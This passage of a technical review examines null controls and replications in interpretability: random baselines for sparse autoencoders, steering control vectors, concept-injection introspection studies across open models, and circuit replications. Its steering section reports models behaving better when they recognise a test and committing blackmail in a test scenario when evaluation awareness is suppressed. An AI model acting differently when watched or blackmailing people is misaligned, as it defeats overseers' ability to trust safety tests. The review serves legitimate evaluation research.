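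The description and editing scores fit the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random. Under that baseline's rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can rotate until its similarity to the feature is 0.6. The baselines with fully frozen parts did worse, so these measures clearly detect some effect of training. With a frozen decoder, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had description scores above 0.7.

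The random baseline is most damaging for probing. At one setting, features with entirely random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as trained ones. The test uses the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and among that many, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. That fits the evidence, since an autoencoder can find real features and still get a score that a random one could match.

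### Why beating a random network is a low bar

Failing a test against a random network casts serious doubt on a claim, but a claim that passes may still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, and testing against a random network mainly helps detect one of them.

Estimation error occurs when the result changes with the random seed or the sample of prompts, or when the researcher ran many tests and didn't correct for them. Ordinary statistical methods deal with this. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction but the model stores the concept some other way. A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher measures that a probe can read sentiment from a layer and then claims that the layer computes it. Testing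 on random networks is a good way to expose this mismatch. The BERT experiment has both this mismatch and estimation error.

The remaining failure is non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons* treats as the most serious. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the method will return one of them, and which one may depend only on the random seed.

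Suppose a tiny network has to pass on a yes-or-no signal. Components A and B each carry a full copy, and the output is "yes" if either is on. A researcher tests whether a circuit is sufficient by switching off everything outside it. A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does B alone, so the researcher might conclude that A produces the behaviour or that B does, depending on which they tested. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because each has one component. Both claims would also easily beat a random baseline, because a random network would usually fail to pass on the signal.

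Switching off one component at a time shows that both claims are false. If the network relied only on A, switching off A and leaving B on would break it. The network still works in that case, and it also works with only B switched off, so either component is enough.

*The Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, because the behaviour has more than one sufficient cause. It mainly affects causal methods such as removing components. Probes and autoencoders more often suffer from underspecification, where many models fit the same data. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the data had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and autoencoders could rebuild most of it from the wrong directions. The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, as TopK seems to have done by fixing the number of active features, while overdetermination calls for intervening in more ways.

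Non-identifiability also makes a failed replication hard to interpret. One team could find explanation A and another explanation B, both through careful experiments with strong results against random networks, and each would seem to have refuted the other. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits when the evidence can't narrow them to one.

*The Dead Salmons* argues that researchers who hope to recover the one algorithm a network really implements need, more than anyone, evidence that singles it out, even if they might regard all this as a complaint about weak methods. That is right, but it doesn't show that such evidence can't be found. In the network with A and B, one extra kind of intervention was enough to provide it. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival algorithms.

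### Control directions in steering

Steering experiments also need a null test, in which researchers replace the direction rather than the network. As in SteerCheck, this tests whether a vector works through its content or merely by disturbing the model. Researchers use several kinds of control vector, each to rule out a different alternative explanation.

| Control vector | Explanation that it can rule out | Explanation that remains |
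| --- | --- | --- |
| Random direction, any length | Any disturbance of the activations has this effect | The steering vector disturbs them more because it is longer |
| Random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has this effect | Directions that occur in real text affect the model more than arbitrary ones |
| Difference between two unrelated sentences, at the same length | Any vector made by this recipe has this effect | The steering vector carries something other than its name |

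A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any direction that the model uses. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and a given one is about 0.02. A random direction may have little effect on a model even when any vector made from real sentences would have a strong one. Researchers can make the random control stricter by drawing directions that vary in the same way as real activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their autoencoders. A vector made from unrelated sentences is stricter still, because it is built the same way as the vector under test.

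A language model sometimes recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. To measure how much this improves safety test results, Anthropic built vectors that represent being tested and used them to suppress that representation in Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results from the system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's tests. Suppressing one vector, "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. The other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects on both dimensions".

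The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith describes the experiment in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary marked as AI-generated. The team gave the model a scenario in which it could blackmail somebody. They made some steering vectors from sentence pairs that contrast a test with real use, and others from pairs unrelated to tests or ethics. In one unrelated pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

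The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of the test. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail and often said that it was in an evaluation. The team also monitored scores on mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not broken the model. According to Smith, the effects did not always grow or shrink steadily with the steering strength.

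Smith's account is second-hand and gives neither rates nor sample sizes, so it is uncertain how close the match was. If the account is right, the random controls in Anthropic's experiment were too weak to show that the effect came from the content of the vector. An unrelated pair might have had as large an effect in Claude too, but the GLM-5 results don't establish that. The UK team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably revealing real changes in behaviour under test, and asked for more work before anyone relies on them.

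There is some direct evidence that a vector of this kind can have the effect it is named for. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, for instance by adding type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it was being evaluated. A steering vector then made the model act as though it were deployed. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, this resembles a positive control, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the vector.

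Even a perfect control would leave one ambiguity. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's suggestion that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that thought would increase harmful behaviour in tests without revealing how the model behaves in ordinary use. The usual conclusion would then be wrong even if the vector represented exactly what its name implies.

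### Matching the control to the search

Anthropic tried several vectors, and one stood out. Researchers often report the best of many settings, as Lindsey did for layer and strength. A single random vector is not a fair comparison for the best result of a search. The control has to be a search-matched null, which is the best of an equal number of random candidates, chosen in the same way.

Suppose a model commits blackmail in 30% of runs, and a researcher tests 100 candidate vectors on 50 runs each. If none of the vectors has any effect, the observed rates will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest will be about 46% on average. A single random control vector will probably score near 30%, so the best candidate will seem to have an effect. But the best of 100 random vectors will also score about 46% on average. If the tests are independent,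 the chance that at least one of 100 useless candidates passes the usual 5% significance threshold is over 99%.

The test in *The Dead Salmons* handles this correctly if the researcher repeats "the whole analysis", including the search for the best candidate, on each random draw. T is then the best candidate's score, and the researcher compares it with the best score from each draw. Korznikov and colleagues' probing comparison handles this correctly too, because it compares the best of 73,728 trained features with the best of the same number of random ones.

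The drawback is that twenty random repetitions of a search over 100 candidates, with 50 runs per candidate, take 100,000 runs. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to choose the best candidate on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. This removes the luck from the estimate and can show that the effect is real, but not that it comes from the vector's content. The bookshelf result suggests that directions with no relevant meaning can have real effects. If the true effects of random vectors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the strongest of 100 will raise the rate by about 12 points, and it will do so again on new prompts. A researcher therefore still has to compare the chosen vector with the strongest of 100 random vectors, preferably on fresh data as well.

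In Anthropic's experiment, the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector had the strongest effect of the vectors for evaluation awareness, so it should be compared with the strongest of an equal number of control vectors. The weaker results of the other awareness vectors are also a problem, because if suppressing awareness of a test causes misbehaviour, suppressing it with those vectors should cause misbehaviour too, unless they capture the concept poorly.

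### When a control is too strict

A search can also distort the choice of controls. The UK team tested many unrelated pairs, and Smith singles out the bookshelf pair. If that pair was the most extreme, comparing it with a typical targeted vector is unfair to the targeted vector. It is better to rank the targeted vector among all the controls. If one of 19 control vectors matches or beats it, the formula for p gives (1 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.10. If ten of them do, p is 0.55, and there is little reason to think the content matters.

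A control can also be too strict if it is related to the concept being tested. A sentence pair about shelves seems unrelated to safety tests, but the model's vectors for the two may overlap. "Top" and "bottom" also describe ranks and scores, and a model might represent two bare sentences that differ in one word as test material. Part of the bookshelf vector would then represent evaluation awareness, and the effect of that part would support the original claim instead of undermining it.

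The results give this idea some support but don't prove it. The bookshelf vector raised blackmail in one direction and talk of evaluations in the other, as a vector for evaluation awareness should, whereas damage to the model would probably have similar effects in both directions. But a vector that influences blackmail in some other way could also have opposite effects when its sign changes.

If the targeted vector and the control have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, and the behaviour depends only on the component along the targeted vector, in proportion to it, the control will have c times the effect. A similarity of 0.3 would explain 30% of the targeted effect, well short of a match. To match it, the control would have to be more than three times as long, or the model would have to be so close to a tipping point that a small push is enough. A tipping point is quite possible,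 because each run ends in either blackmail or no blackmail.

A researcher can test the explanation by removing the overlap from the control before steering with it. With v̂ as the targeted vector scaled to length 1, the remainder is

u′ = u − (u · v̂)v̂

If u′ no longer affects blackmail, the original control was too strict. If it still does, the bookshelf vector affects blackmail through another mechanism, and the targeted vector might too. A team that steers at every layer, as the UK team did, has to remove the overlap at every layer.

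A commenter on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* has already tried something close to this. The post reports another steering experiment, in which pushing a model towards the idea of an automatic grader was accompanied by lower agreeableness and more manipulative answers to personality questions. The commenter repeated the experiment with code written by Claude. Before steering, the commenter removed what the vectors for the evaluator and the grading criterion had in common, to isolate the contribution of each.

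The subtraction removes only the part of the model's representation of being tested that v captures. If v captures half of it, u′ may still contain some of the other half, and its effect will look unrelated to evaluation awareness when it isn't. Testing many unrelated pairs from different subjects reduces this risk, because they are unlikely all to overlap with evaluation awareness by accident. If most of their vectors still change the blackmail rate as much as v does, overlap is a poor defence of the original claim.

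## Concept injection: one claim replicated across many models

At least eight studies have tried Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on open-weight models. Some conclude that it works, some that it fails, and some that it works for reasons unrelated to introspection. Two studies used the same model and got opposite results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the studies injected the vector, what they counted as success, and which part of the claim they measured.

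### What Lindsey found in Claude

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each succeeded about 20% of the time over 50 randomly selected words. A reply counted as a success only if the judge found that it answered yes, identified the right concept, reported the detection before naming the concept, and was coherent. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models claimed no detections in 100 trials.

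These control trials show that the models don't say yes out of habit, but they contain no injection, so they can't show whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and the yes answers did not increase. In another variant, Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This let the model mention the injected concept without claiming a detection, but the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

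Some of Lindsey's side experiments suggest that a model can notice an injection without knowing its content. The model detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, though only at high strength, and reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. The words the model reported in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

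### A null result on Llama-3.1-405B

Lindsey's results left open whether this ability comes with scale and post-training in general or only with Anthropic's methods. (Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.) An independent researcher tried to find out using Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It was the closest public match to Claude Opus the researcher could find, although Anthropic does not disclose Opus's size.

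The main sweep used the same layout as the earlier 400-reply example of upper bounds, with "love" and "all caps" as the concepts and five strengths from 5 to 18. The researcher injected the vectors at layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked in Claude, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the replies by Lindsey's four criteria. The 400 replies included no hits, and the 80 control trials produced no false alarms. Trials at layers 70, 90 and 100 and a finer sweep of strengths produced no hits either.

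A reply counts as a hit only if it is coherent and names the concept, and in Llama these requirements conflicted. Below an injection strength of about 11 for "all caps", and somewhat less for "love", Llama's replies made sense but didn't mention the concept. Above that strength, Llama named the concept in nonsense, such as "caps" repeated dozens of times. As strength rises, fewer replies are coherent and more name the concept, so hits occur only at strengths where a single reply can do both. Claude has a range of such strengths. In Llama, the finer sweep around the point where the replies changed didn't reveal even a narrow one.

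The researcher listed several reasons why the null result might be wrong. To afford the experiment, they ran a version of the model with weights compressed to 8-bit numbers (FP8 quantisation), which could distort its activations. The injection code also differed from Anthropic's, and the experiment tested only two concepts. Llama might also detect the injection internally without reporting it.

The repeated "caps" show that the code injected the concept, so the intervention probably didn't fail completely. The choice of concepts is a larger worry, because neither "all caps" nor "love" is among the 50 words behind Lindsey's 20% figure. "All caps" is one of Lindsey's hand-picked illustrations. Claude did best with abstract nouns, which should have favoured "love", but Llama may do better with different concepts.

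### The same model at an earlier layer

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran the experiment on the same Llama model and got reports of injections. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others, and they also tested Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba.

| | Null result | Lederman and Mahowald |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | 70, 84, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
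| Strengths | 5 to 18, plus a finer sweep | 3 to 11, with the main results from 7 to 10 |
| Replies in the denominator | All | Coherent replies only |
| Best result for Llama | 0 hits in 400 | At layer 30, 31.7% claimed a detection and 12.9% named the concept |
| False alarms in Llama | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

Layer 30 is about a quarter of the way through the network. Lederman and Mahowald also found little at the depths the null result covered. Their lowest detection rate was 4.3%, at layer 70, and their lowest naming rate was 0.7%, at layer 80. At that naming rate, 400 coherent replies would contain about three hits on average and none 6% of the time. If half the replies were garbled, there would be no hits 25% of the time. At the layer-30 rate, the researcher could have expected about 26 hits even with half the replies garbled.

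The most likely explanation for the null result is therefore that the researcher injected the vectors too late in the network. The researcher had chosen the depth based on Claude and on pilot runs with smaller models, but the depth at which injection works can differ between models with the same mechanism.

The injection strengths may have contributed. Three of the five in the main sweep were above the crossover, and Lederman and Mahowald saw coherence collapse almost completely at a strength of 11. But the teams may have scaled their vectors differently, in which case their strengths aren't directly comparable.

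Not all of the 12.9% would pass Lindsey's test. Lederman and Mahowald told their judge to be very lenient, so that "cold" counted as a correct answer for "snow". They also excluded incoherent replies, which Lindsey counts as failures. Settling the matter would require rerunning the model at layer 30 with Lindsey's criteria and counting every reply.

### Whether Anthropic's post-training is the reason

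The null result in Llama doesn't support the researcher's tentative conclusion that Anthropic's post-training, and probably the Assistant character it creates, lets Claude stay coherent under injections that make Llama incoherent. Claude and Llama also differ in pretraining data, and probably in size and architecture, so even a well-established failure in Llama would not show that post-training explains the difference. The results at layer 30 also cast doubt on whether Llama failed.

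A better test compares versions of one model at different stages of training. Lindsey's base models, which had no post-training, raised many false alarms, and none did better with injections than without. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3.1-32B through its published training stages. Lindsey is a co-author, so the work is not fully independent of the original.

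After supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, OLMo reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and OLMo reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. When the team ran DPO themselves, the difference was 14.4 points, and it shrank to 0.6 when they shuffled the preferences.

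Post-training therefore seems to matter, but an ordinary method used on an open model is enough to produce some detection. After DPO, OLMo detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of trials, so something about Anthropic's models or methods might still explain why Claude does so much better.

### Noticing an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's criteria combine detection and identification. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate, and that the models they tested detect a disturbance but then guess its content. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words.

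They reason that if a model had access to the content, its wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept. The lenient grading weakens this argument. The judge counted any related word as correct, so the wrong guesses were bound to be unrelated. The preference for "apple" still needs an explanation, but experiments that change one ability more than the other are better evidence for the separation.

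In one of these, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, Qwen typically produced a wrong guess after about 12 words and a correct one after about 43. So naming the concept seems to depend partly on the vector acting on the reply as the model writes it.

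*Introspection or entropy?* tests the same point in 14 open-weight models from five families. The experimenter asks the model whether it detects a thought about, say, oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. If the model could read the injected concept, it should lean more towards "yes" when it matches the one in the question. No model showed a significant difference.

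The mismatch test is evidence against the models identifying what was injected, but it doesn't settle whether they detect the injection. A model that detects an injection but can't read its content would lean towards "yes" equally in both conditions, as Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore goes too far in taking the result as evidence that the models have no internal representation of the injected state.

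### A general push towards "yes"

A more serious objection to detection is that adding a vector may make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey's unrelated questions were meant to rule this out, but comparing answers can miss it. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token. Let

d = logit("yes") − logit("no")

If the model can answer only yes or no, the odds of "yes" are e^d. Suppose an injection adds 5 to d for every question, and d starts at −4 for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?". The chance of "yes" to the first question rises from 2% to 73%, while the chance for the second stays below 0.1%. Someone who looks only at the answers will conclude that the injection affected only the question about introspection, even though it raised d by the same amount for both.

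Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, measured d directly. In Mistral Small (22 billion parameters), injecting "all caps" raised d for the detection question but had much the same effect on the control question, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The effects on the two questions were also similar across layers. Godet saw the same in smaller Qwen and Llama models and attributed the apparent introspection to noise. A commenter who repeated the test on two Gemma models with Lindsey's recipe got more mixed results: for some concepts the answers to both questions shifted together, and for others only the answers to the detection question shifted.

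In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the shifts for detection and factual questions matched almost perfectly in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. At the strongest setting in the first layer, the shift was 3.19 for detection and 3.22 for factual questions. The team scored the model's detection accuracy there at 97.3% after correcting for its usual preference for "no". But d started at −3.96, so a shift of 3.19 would still leave the model answering "no". The high accuracy reflects a general shift that was usually too small to change the answer.

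They then gave the model tasks where a push towards "yes" wouldn't help. When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which it was, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the injection was in early layers. These figures come from the best of many settings, but each localisation result rests on 500 predictions, so luck can't explain 88%. Even a small model can therefore use information about where its activations were disturbed, although this doesn't show up in its answers to the yes-or-no question.

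### Large effects behind an average of zero

*Introspection or entropy?* makes the broadest comparison of detection with factual questions. It subtracts the shift in d for the factual questions from the shift for the detection question, so a positive score means the injection had a specific effect on detection. The mean score is +0.013, but individual models range from −2.83 (Qwen-32B) to +4.14 (Qwen-1.7B), with OLMo-7B at −2.79 and Llama-3B at +3.27. A score of 4.14 means the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by a factor about 63 times as large for detection as for the factual questions.

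The reported 95% interval for the mean, −0.14 to +0.16, makes the zero look more precise than it is. With 14 models, those four scores alone imply an interval of at least about ±1 if each model counts as one observation. The narrow interval must come from treating many measurements of the same model as independent, so it is weak evidence about models in general. The mean also combines models that seem to support Lindsey's claim with models that contradict it.

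The proposed explanation is that injection makes a model less certain. Answers that start as a strong "no" shift towards "yes", and those that start close to zero shift less. If so, answers that start as a strong "yes" should shift towards "no". To test this, *Introspection or entropy?* also includes questions about whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control without an injection.

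The results only partly fit the lost-certainty explanation. In Qwen-235B, both kinds of question moved towards "no", as expected from lost certainty. In Mistral-123B, the control-trial question moved towards "no" while the factual questions moved towards "yes". This is hard to explain by lost certainty, but a model that detected the injection might answer this way. Qwen-14B became more inclined to say that it was in a control trial, the opposite of detection. When the data are plotted by question, strong preferences in either direction tend to shrink, so lost certainty probably contributes, but it leaves much of the difference between models unexplained.

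Lederman and Mahowald's controls suggest that the push towards "yes" is real but explains only part of the effect. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that setting. At many other layers, a model under injection was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

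An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between these two questions at early layers as evidence of direct access to internal states. The later version dropped that interpretation because longer prompts about the model itself also lowered detection. The prompt about another model had been much longer, which could explain most of the gap.

They also looked inside the models in trials where the model replied that there was no injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection tended to lower the ratio. These results are hard to explain by a push toward "yes" that affects every question alike, at least in these two large models.

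### Asking after the vector is gone

In most of these experiments, the vector was still active when the model produced its answer. A co-author of the *Latent Introspection* paper criticized *Introspection or entropy?* for this, arguing that an active vector adds noise to the answer and makes the concept's name more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid both problems by injecting the concept only while the model processes an earlier exchange, so any later effect has to come from what the model stored during that exchange.

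By default, injecting a concept barely changed the answers of the team's main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With a document explaining how introspection could work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The model was most accurate, at 84%, when the team asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and added meaningless filler text to the prompt. They concede that a model could answer the vague question only because the concept is still active, without noticing that anyone put it there. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as finetuning worked about as well as the correct description, so the model apparently can't tell how the researchers changed it.

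The controls don't fully exclude a general shift. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points for factual questions, but those probabilities started near 0% or 100%, where even a large change in d has little visible effect. Questions on which the model was less certain are a fairer comparison, and for some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift for the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the probability moved more for the confusing questions than for the introspection question.

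Their strongest evidence comes from testing whether the model could identify an injected concept. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts, removed it, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list, shuffled between trials. Because the model answered with a number, the vector could not help just by making the concept's name more likely. They measured how many bits of information the model's choice gave about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

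These figures come from layer 62 of 64, so they show the information available just before the output, where the signal weakened. Information can also remain in a model without the model recognising it as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. With the prompt that produced the best identification, detection was no better than chance.

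Across prompts, the rate of "yes" after an injection correlated with identification (r = 0.68). This may not reflect a shared ability, because the rate is also high under prompts that encourage the model to say yes whether or not there was an injection, and the correlation was not significant in the two larger models tested. Those models still showed signs of detection. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% accuracy, higher than the main model.

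### A mechanism in Gemma

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce the reports. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, and the model claimed to detect an injection about 39% of the time. They used transcoders to look for the features involved. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation in part of a layer.

The researchers found "gate" features that push the model towards "no". These features are most active without an injection and become less active as the injected vector gets stronger. In earlier layers, "evidence carrier" features respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the top gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection, the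 model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Features that push towards "yes" had no comparable effect.

This is better evidence than a behavioural test, because it identifies a route from the injection to the answer and shows that intervening on that route changes the answer. It doesn't entirely settle the dispute over "yes". Many gate features are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the Earth is flat. Suppressing the same gates during factual questions would test this.

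The experiments also suggest that ordinary replies understate what Gemma can detect. Earlier research found a direction in activations that controls whether a model refuses a request. At a lower injection strength, removing this direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. This makes it more plausible that Llama-405B detected injections without reporting them, though finding gates in Gemma does not prove that Llama has them.

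Macar and colleagues call detection robust across prompts, but Lederman and Mahowald found it highly sensitive to them. Both teams tested Qwen3-235B. Macar and colleagues mostly varied how the prompt described the experiment. Detection without false alarms persisted through several of these changes but worsened when the prompt gave hints or no explanation. Lederman and Mahowald also changed what the model had to judge, which is a more demanding test of whether the model's reports concern its own state.

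### Telling an injection from an unusual prompt

Even a specific detection mechanism could respond to anything unusual, not just injections. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel test this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they inject nothing but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections.

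That mistake is understandable when the only other answer is that nothing happened, so the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the basic result but failed the three-way test.

The failure limits what can be inferred from the reports, but it doesn't show that the models lack introspection because, as the researchers note, a system could monitor its own state without knowing what caused it. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection under any condition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that this model was only 55% accurate without a supporting document but 79–94% accurate with one, so its failure to report injections probably depends on the prompt.

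### Which parts have replicated

| Part of the claim | Evidence in open-weight models | Measure | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reports an injection when there is one and not otherwise | Positive in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald), Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues), and Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B (*Can LLMs Introspect?*) | The model's replies | A general push towards "yes" may account for part of it |
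| The model names the concept in its reply | Positive in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B, in up to 12.9% and 13.9% of coherent replies (Lederman and Mahowald) | A lenient judge | The active vector makes the name more likely |
| Information about the concept remains after the vector is gone | Positive in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for most of nine concepts (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Probabilities at a late layer | The model may not recognise the concept as injected |
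| The model can locate the disturbance | Positive in Llama-3.1-8B with early injections (Hahami and colleagues) | Logits for the sentence numbers | An unusual sentence may stand out without any self-monitoring |
| The model can tell an injection from an unusual prompt | Negative in Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B (*Can LLMs Introspect?*) | A choice among three options | Other prompts might help |

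Detection has the widest support, with positive results from several teams in different model families. No replication has matched Lindsey's full result, a rate of about 20% under all four criteria in an unmodified model. Gemma came close, reaching 24.1%, but only after the researchers removed its refusal direction, and that figure counts detection and naming without applying Lindsey's requirement about their order. In a narrower test on Llama-405B, two concepts injected between layers 70 and 100 produced no hits.

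## Replications of circuits and features

Concept injection experiments start from a model's self-reports, whereas other mechanistic claims assign a specific role to a part of the model, such as an attention head or a feature that is active at one token. Researchers trying to replicate such a claim can reproduce the behaviour without finding the part, or find the part and conclude that it does something else.

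### Attention heads that suppress copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict facts a model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English", and a few attention heads push it towards "English". When the researchers multiplied the attention that these heads pay to the false word by a factor α, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer about half the time. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* also sets out to reproduce this finding.

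*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiments with the original code and 10,000 prompts for each model. Most of the results matched. The best α for GPT-2 was 10 instead of the reported 5, but 5 did almost as well. Boosting randomly chosen heads did not have the same effect. The heads in GPT-2 still favoured the same answer when the researchers replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, and boosting them still helped when the sentence structure changed.

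The replication gave less support to the explanation. Ortu and his co-authors thought that the heads suppress the copying of false words. McDougall and colleagues had studied one of the same heads in GPT-2 and concluded that it suppresses copying in general. In the original prompts, the word available for copying was always false, so both explanations predicted the same results (a case of non-identifiability). When the prompt correctly gives the language as English, only a head that suppresses copying in general should make "English" less likely. Campregher and colleagues found that the heads suppress true words too. Boosting them would therefore be a poor way to make a model truthful, since it would make correct answers less likely whenever the prompt is right.

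A third source paper, by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, tested Pythia-1.4B with questions about capital cities. It found that weakening such heads makes true answers less common, and that the heads deal largely with geography. Campregher and his co-authors also found that a head's effect depends on the subject matter, more so in the larger of their two models. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in many other ways.

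Yu and colleagues never got the share of true answers above 20%, while Ortu's team reached about 50%. Campregher and colleagues suspect that Yu's team multiplied a head's attention to every word, not only to the false one, but Yu's paper doesn't specify this. That undocumented choice may explain most of the apparent conflict between the two results.

### Rhyme planning in small open models

In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", the model writes a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the newline, before the model starts the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", trying one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test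 on 25 poems, 70% of the lines ended with the injected word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder in which each feature can write to all later layers. Neither the model nor the transcoder is public. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) therefore tested the claim on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. The tests used six open transcoders and several rhymes, in seven set-ups altogether.

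Jacopin splits the planning claim into three parts: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there. A model that doesn't plan could still meet the first part, because if the one effective position is just before the rhyme, the injection may simply push the word into the output.

Anthropic found its features by tracing back from the word the model wrote to the features that caused it. Jacopin had no tool to do this for the open transcoders, so he used a pronouncing dictionary to look for features whose output directions point to words that rhyme. This method finds features that make a model produce a word, but it could miss features that represent a plan in some other form.

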